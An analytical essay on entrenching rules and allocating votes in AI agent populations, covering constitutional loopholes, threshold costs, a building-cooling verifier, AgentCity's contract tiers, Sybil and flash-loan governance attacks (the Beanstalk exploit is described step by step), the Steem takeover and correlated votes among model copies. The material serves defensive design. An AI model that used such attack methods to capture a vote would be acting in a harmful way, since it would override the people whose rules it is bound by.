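In a five-player game of Nomic, after the second round of turns, three players can change a mutable rule but all five must agree before anyone can touch an immutable one. The rule that demands all five is itself immutable. Suppose Suber had put it among the mutable rules instead. Three players could then:

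1. replace "unanimous" with "a majority" in that rule;
2. vote, by a majority, to make any immutable rule they disliked mutable;
3. rewrite it.

The other two players could object at every step and lose every vote. The extra votes would have been the only protection the immutable rules had beyond that of the mutable ones.

The same weakness can appear wherever one rule protects another. A rule's real protection depends on the easiest route to changing it, and a route is as hard as its hardest step:

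*protection of a rule* = min over routes ( max over steps in the route ( share of votes the step needs ) )

If changing a rule takes a 90% vote but a simple majority can repeal the clause that sets this threshold, the rule is effectively protected only by a simple-majority requirement. Repealing the clause first does require an extra vote, which helps if the majority is likely to break up before the next one. It helps very little against a stable bloc, and agents running on the same model are likely to form one.

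Article V of the US Constitution may have this flaw. Amendments need ratification by three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, but under a proviso, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Thirty-eight states would therefore need the agreement of the 12 smallest to cut those states' representation directly. But the proviso does not bar its own repeal, so the 38 could ratify one amendment deleting it and then a second reallocating the seats, without the consent of any of the 12.

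The text does not settle whether the proviso protects itself from amendment. A defender of the small states would reasonably say that it must do so implicitly, since otherwise it would only make the larger group vote twice. According to Wiki Law School's *Constitution of the United States/Art. V*, scholars dispute whether limits of this kind bind at all. Richard Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that no rule in the Constitution is unamendable.

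New Mexico has come closest to an actual test. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes how section 5 of the state's amending article allowed only a constitutional convention to alter section 1, which set out the ordinary way to amend the constitution. In 1970 the state's attorney general ruled that an ordinary amendment could repeal section 5, which protected section 1 but not itself. Voters had the chance to repeal it in 1965, 1970 and 1971, and declined each time.

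By then the meaning of section 1 had arguably changed anyway, apparently without anyone planning it. The section allowed legislators to propose amendments at any "regular session". In 1964 the state amended a different article, on the legislature, and limited sessions in even-numbered years to a short list of business that did not include constitutional amendments. An earlier attorney general concluded that legislators could now propose amendments only in odd-numbered years. If that was right, the 1964 amendment changed the meaning of the protected section without a convention or any change to its wording.

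Attorneys general only advise, and these opinions partly contradict one another, so the case is weak as law. It is still a good warning to designers that a protected rule depends on the definitions of the words in it. If an agent constitution entrenches "every member has one vote" but defines "member" in an ordinary rule, a majority can take away votes by redefining the word.

### Clauses that no amendment can touch

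Some constitutions go further and put certain subjects beyond amendment altogether. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into federal states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, their editorial for a journal issue on such clauses, note that the drafters wrote it in 1949, after the collapse of the Weimar Republic. Other amendments in Germany need two-thirds of both chambers, but even a unanimous vote can't pass an amendment that Article 79(3) forbids.

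Article 79(3) does not list itself among the provisions it protects. A majority that read it literally could therefore try to repeal it and then amend Article 1. The usual answer is that the clause implicitly protects itself.

*Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) supports this answer. In its theory, the people who establish a constitution have an original power to do so, while the body that amends it has only a delegated power. That body cannot use its power to destroy the terms on which it was given, much as someone with power of attorney cannot use it to rewrite the power of attorney. The people keep their original power and could still replace the whole constitution.

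It's safer to state that a protective clause also protects itself than to leave this implied. Suber's example is "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." If a second clause protected the first instead, the second would need protection too. Hart's answer to Ross explains why a sentence that refers to itself in this way is not meaningless.

Unamendable clauses have become much more common. Roznai reports that 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 had one, compared with 27% of those adopted in 1945–1988 and 53% in 1989–2013. The clauses work only if somebody enforces them. In India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil, courts may strike down an amendment that exceeds the limits on what can be changed. In 1851, an American court struck down an amendment that conflicted with Arkansas's bill of rights, which the state had declared would "forever remain inviolate".

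In an agent population, a program could do the court's job by rejecting any proposal to change a listed rule. The list itself has to be protected in the same way, and the agents must not be able to edit the program. The listed rules would be unamendable only by the agents, because whoever runs the servers can edit both the list and the program. That operator is in roughly the position of Roznai's original power.

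### The cost of a threshold

Making a rule harder to change blocks good changes as well as bad ones. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to weigh these risks. As Ghoroghi summarises it, each class of decision has an *external cost*, the expected harm to people from decisions taken without their agreement, and a *decision cost*, the cost of reaching agreement. A higher threshold for agreement lowers the external cost but raises the decision cost, and the best threshold minimises their sum.

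Here is a small example. Ten agents vote, and a proposal needs *k* of them. At most 10 − *k* agents can find themselves outvoted, and each loses *L* when that happens. Let the cost of reaching agreement be *k*², since the last few votes are usually the hardest to get. The total is

*L*(10 − *k*) + *k*²

| Type of rule | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, *L* = 4 | **36** | 52 | 72 | 100 |
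| Significant, *L* = 12 | 100 | **84** | 88 | 100 |
| Severe, *L* = 20 | 164 | 116 | 104 | **100** |

The figures in bold are the lowest in their rows. Any two agents who care about a rule on message formats might be allowed to change it, whereas changing a rule about seizing a member's funds should require everyone's agreement. The calculation gives a simple majority no special status, but it leaves out a practical advantage of requiring one. Under a threshold of two, one pair can pass a rule and another pair can repeal it on the next turn, indefinitely.

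Agents change the second term, the difficulty of reaching agreement, the most. They can read a proposal and vote in seconds, so suppose this term falls to a tenth of its earlier value, *k*²/10. Unanimity then gives the lowest total even for the minor rule, 10 compared with 19.6 for six votes out of ten. Taken at face value, this suggests that agent populations should require far larger majorities than human populations do.

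But the time spent voting is only one drawback of requiring unanimity. Another is the loss when agents never reach agreement, and the agents in Rehm's fishery voted quickly and still let their communities collapse. If one stubborn or faulty agent can block a necessary repair, unanimity is harmful however fast the agents vote. An operator would have to measure how often good proposals fail before accepting fast voting as a reason to require unanimity.

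The first term, external cost, has a bigger gap. For Buchanan and Tullock, unanimity reduces this cost to zero because nobody suffers a decision they did not accept. That holds only if everyone who might suffer has a vote, and agents can unanimously adopt a rule that harms only people without one.

### Ghoroghi's worst-case version

Ghoroghi adapts the criterion to handle both this problem and the lack of defensible probabilities for energy prices or regulations 20 years ahead. The adapted version replaces expected costs with worst-case costs over the set of forecasts that informed people could reasonably hold. A rule belongs in the entrenched tier if the worst-case external cost of letting the parties present amend it exceeds the worst-case cost of the rigidity and delay that entrenchment brings. The external cost typically falls on absent or future people.

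The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a harmful amendment to a safety rule would do 1,000 units of harm, and estimates of its probability run from 1% to 10%, with 3% the most popular. Estimates of the harm from rigidity run from 20 to 60 units, with 40 the most popular. On the most popular estimates, the expected harm is 30 units if the rule is left open and 40 if it is entrenched, so the rule should stay open. On the worst-case estimates, the figures are 100 and 60, so the rule belongs in the protected tier.

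This makes sense where absent people would bear the loss, since they can't correct the mistake. But the test is easy to manipulate, because its result depends on which forecasts count as reasonable. A drafter who wants a rule entrenched need only insist on a frightening forecast. Rigidity has bad worst cases too. The evolved constitution, for example, kept requiring agents to contribute to a pool that had started to lose money.

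Ghoroghi applies the scheme to an office building on a summer afternoon. The ordinary rules keep the temperature between 21 and 26 degrees, and the tenant's agent may raise the upper limit to 27 for events that come with compensation. A higher, entrenched rule caps occupied rooms at 28 degrees to protect occupants who are more vulnerable to heat than average and take no part in the negotiation. Changing that cap requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human signature. Ghoroghi calls the 28-degree figure "a political choice, not a physical constant".

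At 13:20 an agent for the electricity grid asks the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00. The building operator's agent offers 150, because larger cuts earn more, and plans to achieve this by letting the rooms warm up. A program called the verifier, which must approve plans before they reach the cooling plant, predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, with a margin of error of 1.2. It checks ordinary rules against the central prediction and entrenched rules against the pessimistic end of the margin. The temperature ceiling is entrenched, and the pessimistic figure of 28.7 exceeds it, so the verifier rejects the plan. Within half a minute, the operator's agent proposes cooling the building beforehand and cutting demand by only 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak is now 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 at worst, so the verifier approves the new plan.

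Entrenchment here affects both how hard a rule is to amend and how cautiously the verifier applies it. The second effect is useful, and most discussions of amendment leave it out. If the agents have agreed to the 27-degree limit among themselves, they can accept the risk of a small overshoot, but they have no right to take that risk with the ceiling. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has run the system in a building, and Ghoroghi expects that real margins of error will often be larger.

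### Rigidity in national constitutions

Designers of agent constitutions have no track record to draw on, but political scientists have studied the same trade-off in human governments. Donald Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) compared the constitutions of the American states and some thirty countries. Longer constitutions had more amendments, and those with harder amendment procedures had fewer. Where formal amendment was rare, Lutz suspected that change was happening by other means, such as reinterpretation by judges.

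Too much rigidity can also bring down the whole document. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009) studied constitutions back to 1789 and put their typical life at 19 years. Flexibility was one of the features associated with a longer life. In an extreme case of rigidity, recounted by Roznai, the French constitution of 1791 barred amendments for ten years and then required the approval of three successive legislatures, followed by a special assembly. The monarchy it established fell within a year.

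These findings seem to favour a moderate threshold, but Ginsburg and Melton later questioned whether the formal rule matters much. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they argued that a country's "amendment culture", meaning its habits and attitudes about changing the constitution, predicts how often it does so better than the formal rule does. They estimated this culture from how often the country had amended its previous constitution. A threshold that is easy to meet in a country with one dominant party can be practically impossible to meet in a divided one.

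U.S. history offers a version of this comparison. For most of that history, amendments passed under Article V from time to time, but *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* (Albert, 2023) argues that every attempt is now bound to fail, whatever its subject. Nobody has ever formally amended Article V itself, so the added difficulty must come from changes in politics.

All of this evidence is correlational, and countries choose their amendment rules for reasons that also affect how long their constitutions last. Still, the doubt about formal rules probably applies more strongly to agents. Rehm's fishery used the same majority rule throughout, yet hardly any proposals passed when voters saw the name of the agent they would expel. In an agent population, the equivalent of an amendment culture is how readily the model votes yes under a particular prompt, and an operator can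 alter that without amending the constitution.

Raising the threshold helps even less when the voters are similar. Suppose each of ten agents votes for a proposal with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, raising the threshold makes a large difference, because the proposal gets at least six votes 97% of the time, at least nine 38% of the time, and all ten 11% of the time. If they are copies that always vote alike, it passes 80% of the time under any of these thresholds. An operator would learn more from testing how the agents vote on a batch of good and bad proposals than from debating whether to require a two-thirds or three-quarters majority.

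### AgentCity's three tiers

*AgentCity* proposes a blockchain economy in which agents write the contracts. It does not let agents change its most basic rules, so it needs no threshold for agents to amend them. Ruan and Zhang arrange the contracts in three tiers, each subject to the one above it.

The top tier holds five foundational contracts, which only humans can alter. They cover the economy's mandate and hard limits, the identity of each agent and its owner, the powers of two kinds of administrative agent, and the register of approved software. The middle tier holds the meta-contracts, which set the procedures for making laws, carrying out work and settling disputes. Humans also write these, and agents cannot amend them in the current design, although an appendix sketches how they might one day. The bottom tier holds the operational contracts, which agents write. Each one divides a piece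 of work into tasks and sets their budgets, deadlines, quality standards and required skills.

For the agents, then, the three tiers are only two: rules they can change and rules they can't. Humans also set the numbers that determine how agents get work and keep their reputations. These include how quickly an old bad mark fades, which humans control because every agent with a bad mark would like it to fade faster. Ruan and Zhang accept that this limits their claims, and describe their agents as governing their own tasks but unable to reform the institutions.

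The arrangement closes the two-step route, because agents can't vote to change the rules that protect other rules. But it also keeps agents from using their local knowledge to improve any rule above the bottom tier. If the voting procedure works badly, the agents who have to use it can't repair it. The administrative agents that turn an approved proposal into a working contract could still bypass the tiers. A program checks that each figure in the contract matches the one in the proposal, but Ruan and Zhang otherwise assume that these agents are honest.

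No one yet knows whether any of this works. The April 2026 version of *AgentCity* lists 25 preregistered hypotheses but reports no results. Its main experiment, with 200 agents and 40 runs, was still in progress, and the only completed work was a pilot in which five agents used mock contracts. The main experiment compares no rules, rules in prompts, rules in contracts, and contracts with financial incentives. None of these conditions lets agents amend the upper tiers, so the results cannot show whether barring them from doing so helps.

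### Sorting six rules

Suppose three firms share a warehouse, and each has four agents that book its loading bays. Each agent has one vote, for a total of twelve. Changing an ordinary rule takes seven votes, and changing an entrenched one takes ten. Two firms together have eight votes, so they can outvote the third on ordinary rules but need two of its agents to change an entrenched one. Rules in a closed tier change only if the managers of all three firms agree. The table sorts six rules using Ghoroghi's test.

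| Rule | Worst result if agents can amend it easily | Worst result if they cannot | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents book a bay two hours ahead | Some lorries wait | A bad schedule lasts all season | Ordinary |
| 2. An agent that overstays loses its next booking | Two firms shut out the third | Overstaying goes unpunished | Split |
| 3. Each firm has four votes | Two firms take the third's votes | A new tenant waits for a vote | Entrenched |
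| 4. Nobody stores more than 500 litres of flammable liquid | A fire injures workers and neighbours | Lost storage income | Closed |
| 5. A list defines "flammable liquid" | The same fire | The list goes out of date | Closed, with an exception |
| 6. The amendment clause | Every other protection fails | A poor procedure lasts longer | Entrenched, partly closed |

The first rule is an easy case because the agents know more about the traffic than anyone else, and if they get it wrong they can change it again next week.

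Two firms could raise the penalty in rule 2, which looks just as routine, to a year's ban on the day the third firm's lorry breaks down in a bay. Entrenching the whole rule would make the penalty too hard to adjust, and the agents will need to adjust it as they see how often others overstay. It is better to separate the penalty from its maximum, as Ghoroghi separates the comfort band from the ceiling. Seven votes can set any penalty up to a week's exclusion, and changing that maximum takes ten.

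Rule 3 resembles the Senate proviso, and it fails in the same way unless rule 6 is at least as hard to change. If seven votes could amend rule 6, two firms would first lower the requirement for entrenched rules from ten votes to seven and then take away the third firm's votes. So amending rule 6 has to require ten votes. The sentence in rule 6 that reserves rules 4 and 5 for the managers has to go in the closed tier with those rules, because otherwise ten agents could delete it and then raise the storage limit.

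The twelve agents cannot amend the storage limit because the people who would be hurt in a fire have no vote. Even a unanimous decision would not reassure those people.

A designer is most likely to misplace the list in rule 5, because it reads like a technical appendix, and those usually go with the ordinary rules. But if agents can take paint thinner off the list, they can store as much of it as they like without amending rule 4. This is the same problem as New Mexico's "regular session". Removing an item should therefore need the managers' approval. Adding one is less dangerous, and the agents may be the first to notice that a new product is flammable, so seven votes could be enough.

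The exception creates two problems. If additions are easy and removals are hard, the list will tend to grow, as the file of shared instructions did when agents kept adding prohibitions to it. Two firms could also use the easy additions to ban whatever the third firm stores. An expiry date would limit both problems. Article V included one when it protected a clause on the slave trade from amendment until 1808. In the warehouse, an addition might lapse after three months unless the managers confirm it.

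## Who gets a vote when agents can be copied

The warehouse gives each firm four votes, however many agents it runs. If every agent had a vote instead, the third firm could start five more copies of its booking agent just before a ballot. It would then have nine votes to the other firms' combined eight and could rewrite any ordinary rule alone. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party gains votes by creating many identities that it controls.

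A higher threshold helps only a little. If everyone else has *H* votes and a proposal needs a share *q* of the total, the attacker needs at least

*H* × *q*/(1 − *q*)

votes. Against eight opponents, that is 16 votes for a two-thirds majority and 40 for the five-sixths that the warehouse requires for entrenched rules. Hiring 40 people to win a vote about loading bays would be absurd, but a copied agent only has to read the proposal and answer once. At one cent per answer, 40 votes cost 40 cents.

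Votes therefore have to depend on something harder to copy than an agent. The table compares the usual options, assuming the other voters have 100 votes in total and a simple majority decides.

| Votes go to | What control costs | Cheaper ways to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 101 copies | – |
| Each principal | 101 people or firms | Shell companies, bought votes |
| Stake | More tokens than the other voters hold | Borrowed tokens, other people's deposits |
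| Record | More good work than the other voters have done | Buying an established account |
| Fixed seats | A majority of the seats | Influence over whoever fills them |

### Votes tied to owners

In AgentCity, every agent that does paid work has one vote, whatever its deposit or reputation. To discourage copying, Ruan and Zhang require a deposit for each agent and have an administrative agent link it to a responsible person or organisation when it registers. Anything the agent later creates, including other agents, inherits the same owner, and the link stays on the public ledger. Penalties follow this chain of ownership back to the human, who can lose the deposit, and a panel of human judges can freeze all of one owner's agents together.

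The chain shows how many agents each owner has, but the design's main text sets no limit on that number. An attacker needs 201 deposits to outvote 200 honest agents. At $10 each, the deposits total $2,010, which the attacker gets back unless somebody proves wrongdoing. Ruan and Zhang's test for whether a deposit deters cheating on a task also applies here. The chance of detection multiplied by the amount of the deposit forfeited must exceed the gain from cheating. With a 50% chance of detection and full forfeiture, the 201 deposits deter only attacks that would gain less than $1,005.

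AgentCity also checks for voting blocs. Agents rank all the options on a ballot, and software compares the rankings of every pair of agents using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If a suspicious bloc holds a critical share of the votes, the proposal has to wait. Ruan and Zhang expect to catch five agents that submit identical rankings, because they assume that unconnected agents would average a τ of about 0. But honest agents running on the same model will often rank the options alike. The software would then either flag those agents or need a looser limit that lets real blocs through. Ruan and Zhang accept that the check may miss small blocs and blocs that coordinate only on important votes.

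A simpler way to use the ownership chain would be to give each principal one vote, split equally among its agents. A hundred copies would then have a hundredth of a vote each, so nobody would gain voting power by making copies.

Someone must then establish that the principals are separate. In the warehouse, three leases are enough to show this, but on an open network somebody has to check. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch et al., 2024), a survey of attacks on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), discusses checking identity documents and "proof of personhood", which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. DAOs control their funds and rules through votes recorded on a blockchain. The survey also describes Optimism, a blockchain network with two voting houses, one that counts tokens and another that counts people. An attacker has to capture both houses to pass a proposal that needs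 approval from each.

Identity checks don't stop people from selling their votes. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that any system in which voters create their own cryptographic keys in an uncontrolled setting is open to vote buying and coercion, even if it checks their identities. A principal can sell its vote by handing the buyer control of its agent. One vote per principal also gives a firm that sends one lorry a week as much say as a firm that sends a hundred.

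### Votes tied to records and seats

Votes are harder to buy when agents earn them by doing good work and can't transfer them. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 organisations. One of them, DxDao, uses voting tokens of this kind, and its largest voter has about 5% of the votes.

A designer could also weight votes by AgentCity's reputation scores. After each task, an agent's score becomes

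*new score* = *λ* × *old score* + (1 − *λ*) × *result*

where the result measures how well the agent did and *λ* sets how slowly the past fades. If *λ* is 0.9 and the top result is 1, an agent that starts at 0.5 needs 16 perfect tasks to pass 0.9. That sounds like a reasonable barrier, but AgentCity does start every agent at 0.5, so two newcomers would have as many votes as one flawless veteran. Voting weight would have to start at zero.

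Even then, an operator with enough work to hand out could build a hundred records in the time it takes to build one. The operator could also earn a good record with an expensive model and then run a different model behind the same account. The record would then describe an agent that no longer exists, a problem that hardly arises with people.

Fixed seats make copying pointless, because the number of votes doesn't depend on the number of agents. An attacker has to win over the people or agents in the seats, or whoever appoints them. For AgentCity's panel of human judges, Ruan and Zhang recommend seven members and put the price of bribing the panel at no less than five deposits. If the seven deposits total the value of the project at stake, five deposits are 71% of that value. Ruan and Zhang call bribery at that price irrational, but it would still be profitable for an attacker who could take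 the whole project.

### Beanstalk

Most DAOs weight votes by the number of tokens a voter holds, because anyone can open any number of accounts on a blockchain. Somebody who spreads 100 tokens over 50 accounts still has 100 votes. This prevents Sybil attacks but lets people buy control. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) object that wealthy minorities accumulate voting power and that the system rewards people for selling votes.

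An attack pays if the votes cost less than the assets they control. In March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found that the treasury of one organisation, Ampleforth, was worth about five times as much as all the tokens eligible to vote, even without counting Ampleforth's own tokens. Buying enough tokens might have been difficult, since the two largest decentralised exchanges had only about 9% of the necessary amount available, but an attacker can also borrow them.

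Beanstalk issued a digital coin, the Bean, that was supposed to stay at one dollar. People who deposited certain tokens received votes on changes to its code. An ordinary proposal took effect only after voting had closed, so tokens that somebody deposited afterwards couldn't affect it. An emergency path let a proposal take effect while voting was still open, provided that at least a day had passed since its submission and two-thirds of the voting power supported it. gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reconstructs how an attacker used this path in April 2022:

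1. On 16 April, the attacker submitted two proposals. One transferred Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, and the other gave $250,000 to Ukraine.
2. A day later, the attacker took out flash loans of more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower has to repay it within the same blockchain transaction, and otherwise the whole transaction is cancelled.
3. The attacker exchanged the money for tokens that carried votes and deposited them.
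4. The attacker triggered the emergency path. The contract found a two-thirds majority and carried out the proposals, which sent the funds to the attacker.
5. The attacker exchanged the tokens back and repaid the loans.

Steps 2 to 5 took place in a single transaction, so nobody could respond between the vote and the theft. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the attacker briefly held about 80% of the votes. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes the donation to Ukraine as a disguise for the theft.

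Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker made only about $76 million, partly because Beanstalk's team destroyed the stolen Beans. The Paypers reported that a security firm had audited the contracts before the developers introduced this flaw. The project then replaced token voting with a wallet that several community members control jointly.

The one-day wait failed because it came before the attacker had borrowed any votes. It gave honest voters a day to notice the proposal, but the deciding votes were counted the next day. Agent populations face the same problem if they draw up the electoral roll at the moment of voting. An operator could start a thousand copies, have them vote, and shut them down a minute later, much as the attacker borrowed a billion dollars for a few seconds.

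### Steem

Steem, a blockchain for social media, shows that people can also lend their votes without knowing it. Twenty elected "block producers" ran its servers, and 17 of them had to approve any change to the rules. Each coin holder could vote for up to 30 candidates.

Steemit, the company behind the network, held about 20% of all coins and had promised not to vote with them. In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON, bought the company. It was still unclear how Sun would use the coins, so the producers changed the software to block votes made with them. On 2 March, newcomers replaced all 20 producers within an hour and reversed that change (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*).

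Many of the votes came from coins that customers had left with cryptocurrency exchanges. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that Binance, Huobi and Poloniex had together committed over 42 million units of voting power this way. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had thought the change was a routine upgrade and would probably withdraw the votes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called it a "de facto bribe attack", because exchanges offered people convenience and took their votes in return.

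The way Steem counted votes made the takeover complete. All of a holder's 30 votes carried the full weight of the holder's coins, so a bloc with slightly more than half the voting coins could fill every seat. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, contrast this with cumulative voting, in which holders divide their weight among their candidates. Suppose Steem had used it. An attacker who wanted 17 seats would have had to spread *A* coins over 17 candidates, while defenders with *D* coins could concentrate on the four they needed to block changes. The attacker would have succeeded only if

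*A*/17 > *D*/4

which means holding more than 81% of the voting coins. TRON itself uses cumulative voting.

Another blockchain, EOSIO, avoided a similar takeover in 2021. Its block producers stopped the founding company from controlling coins it planned to transfer to another firm. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers, but the disputed coins were also only about 6% of the supply, compared with 20% on Steem.

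Agents will often have custodians. A platform that hosts agents for hundreds of principals can probably cast all their votes, and so can anyone who breaks into it. One vote per principal gives no protection against this unless principals approve important votes themselves, with keys the platform doesn't hold.

### Earlier counts and locked tokens

The usual answer to flash loans is a snapshot, which counts holdings at a fixed moment before voting starts, so a borrower who must repay within one transaction has nothing when voting begins. But Feichtinger and colleagues warn that some organisations wait only one block, a few seconds, between a proposal and its snapshot. That stops flash loans but gives other holders no time to activate their votes.

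A snapshot doesn't stop people who buy tokens well before a vote. Compound, a lending service, waited almost two days before counting members' tokens, but in July 2024, 29 accounts still pushed through a proposal that many members strongly disliked. Pahari and colleagues traced over 560,000 of the accounts' tokens to purchases on exchanges in the previous four months and another 118,000 to loans. People on Compound's forum suspected a holding of about 325,000, less than half the real figure. Splitting tokens among accounts gains no votes, but it can hide how many one party has. The accounts cast 82% of the votes in favour in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

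Snapshots let people vote without bearing the consequences, because a holder can sell their tokens the day after the snapshot and still vote. In 2023, an attacker on Indexed Finance bought tokens, proposed to take over the treasury, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens before voting closed. The other members narrowly defeated the proposal.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes weighting holdings by how long the holder has had them. In the simplest version, votes depend on a holder's average balance over, say, 30 days. A one-day loan then counts for a thirtieth of its size, and a flash loan for almost nothing. This also weakens defenders who buy tokens once they notice an attack.

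Locking tokens for weeks exposes voters to the effect of their vote on the token's price. On Steem, voting coins took 13 weeks to withdraw, but exchanges locked their customers' coins anyway, leaving the customers unable to withdraw them. The new leadership then planned an emergency change that would cut the wait to between one and three days. A lock offers little protection if the winners can shorten it, so the lock period belongs among the entrenched rules. *Votes as buy orders* describes how, even with a lock in place, an attacker can buy a token while betting elsewhere that its price will fall, and so lose nothing if the attack ruins its value.

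For agents, the equivalent of a snapshot is to fix the electoral roll before anyone submits the proposal. A 30-day membership requirement would also exclude copies started just for one vote. Neither measure stops an operator from registering spare agents months ahead, since an idle agent costs almost nothing to keep. Both work much better with a limit on votes per principal.

### How many independent votes

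Suppose that nobody cheats and a hundred agents honestly judge whether an amendment will help. The usual reason for trusting their verdict is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If an odd number *n* of voters decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

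where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. When *p* is above one-half, *P* rises towards 1 as the group grows. With *p* = 0.6, three voters are right 65% of the time, eleven are right 75% of the time, and 101 are right 98% of the time. When *p* is below one-half, a larger group does worse. With *p* = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

The theorem assumes independence, which copies of one model clearly lack. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two agents' results, with 0 meaning that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 that they are always right or wrong together. Correlation makes the average of *n* votes vary more from one question to the next, by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The same variation would come from a smaller group of independent voters, numbering

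*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Agents | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

A hundred agents whose votes have a correlation *ρ* of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent voters. If each agent is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, compared with 98% for a hundred independent voters. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 3.3 here. This number is based only on how much the average vote varies, so it is a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority.

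An operator can measure *ρ*, the correlation between agents' mistakes, on old proposals whose effects are known. Suppose two agents are each right on 80% of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64%. If both are right on 70%, the correlation is (0.70 − 0.64)/(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.375, and such agents would count as at most about 2.7 independent voters, however many there were.

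Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The 60% is not a value of *ρ*, because it leaves out the questions that at least one model got right. The rate may also be different for votes on amendments.

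Correlation between agents' votes matters when the group relies on voting to find out whether a rule will work. Some amendments, though, have no right answer. If the three firms disagree about who should get the early-morning bays, the vote settles a conflict of interest, and it doesn't matter that one firm's four agents think alike.

### Copies and mixed groups in NomicLaw

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) compared groups of copies with mixed groups in a lawmaking game inspired by Suber's. It used ten open-source models, most of them small and all now old. Some games had five copies of one model, and others had one agent from each of the ten. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law for a dilemma about AI regulation, argued for it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. An agent got 10 points if its proposal won and 5 if it tied.

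Agents voted for their own proposals more often when they played against copies of themselves than in mixed groups. Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds against copies and Qwen 3 in 74%, while the rates in mixed groups ranged from 3% to 44%. So agents with the same tendencies don't necessarily vote as a bloc. If five copies each vote for their own proposal, the result is a five-way tie, for which the game gave each of them 5 points. But the same shared tendencies could easily produce a unanimous vote on a yes-or-no ballot about a single amendment.

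Hota and Jokinen also report more trading of support among copies. Agents returned a vote they had received in the previous round 45% of the time in groups of copies and 16% of the time in mixed groups. Part of this gap comes from group size, since an agent voting at random would return a vote 20% of the time in a group of five copies but 10% of the time in a mixed group of ten. The share of possible voting links between agents that occurred was also higher for copies, at 0.25 against 0.11, but this difference comes entirely from group size. With one vote each, five agents can make at most 5 of 20 possible links and ten agents 10 of 90, which gives the same figures.

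Alliances were about equally unstable in both settings. Agents moved into or out of the winning bloc between rounds 36% of the time among copies and 39% of the time in mixed groups. But influence in the mixed groups was uneven. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2 won 37 of the 90 rounds that had a winner, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Mixing models may reduce self-voting but still leave a few persuasive agents in charge.

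An experiment would need groups of five in both settings to separate the effect of copying from the effect of group size. It should also have the agents vote on proposals with known effects, because NomicLaw measured which proposals won but not whether they were good.

### Seats for model families

One remedy for correlated votes is to give each family of models a fixed number of seats, so that starting more copies would not add votes. If each family had one seat, 90 agents running on one family could no longer outvote 10 running on another by repeating the same judgement.

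Giving each model family a seat is a poor defence against Sybil attacks unless votes also depend on ownership, because an operator can easily rent models from several companies. Agents can also misreport which model they run on. Someone has to define when a modified model counts as a new family, and whoever writes that definition can create or abolish seats. A model's developer would gain power too, because one update could change how a whole seat votes.

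Giving each model family an equal seat can also make decisions worse. Suppose one family judges proposals correctly 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. A majority of the three is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the best family alone. The principals' interests would also suffer. If 90 firms happen to use the same model and 10 use another, equal seats give each of the 10 firms nine times as much say as each of the 90.

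For these reasons, model families make better reviewers than voters. The warehouse could keep its four votes per firm and have agents from three families predict each amendment's effects before the vote. The firms should take a problem seriously if all three foresee it, but three approvals are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because the models may all have missed the same problem.

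## Majorities and quorums

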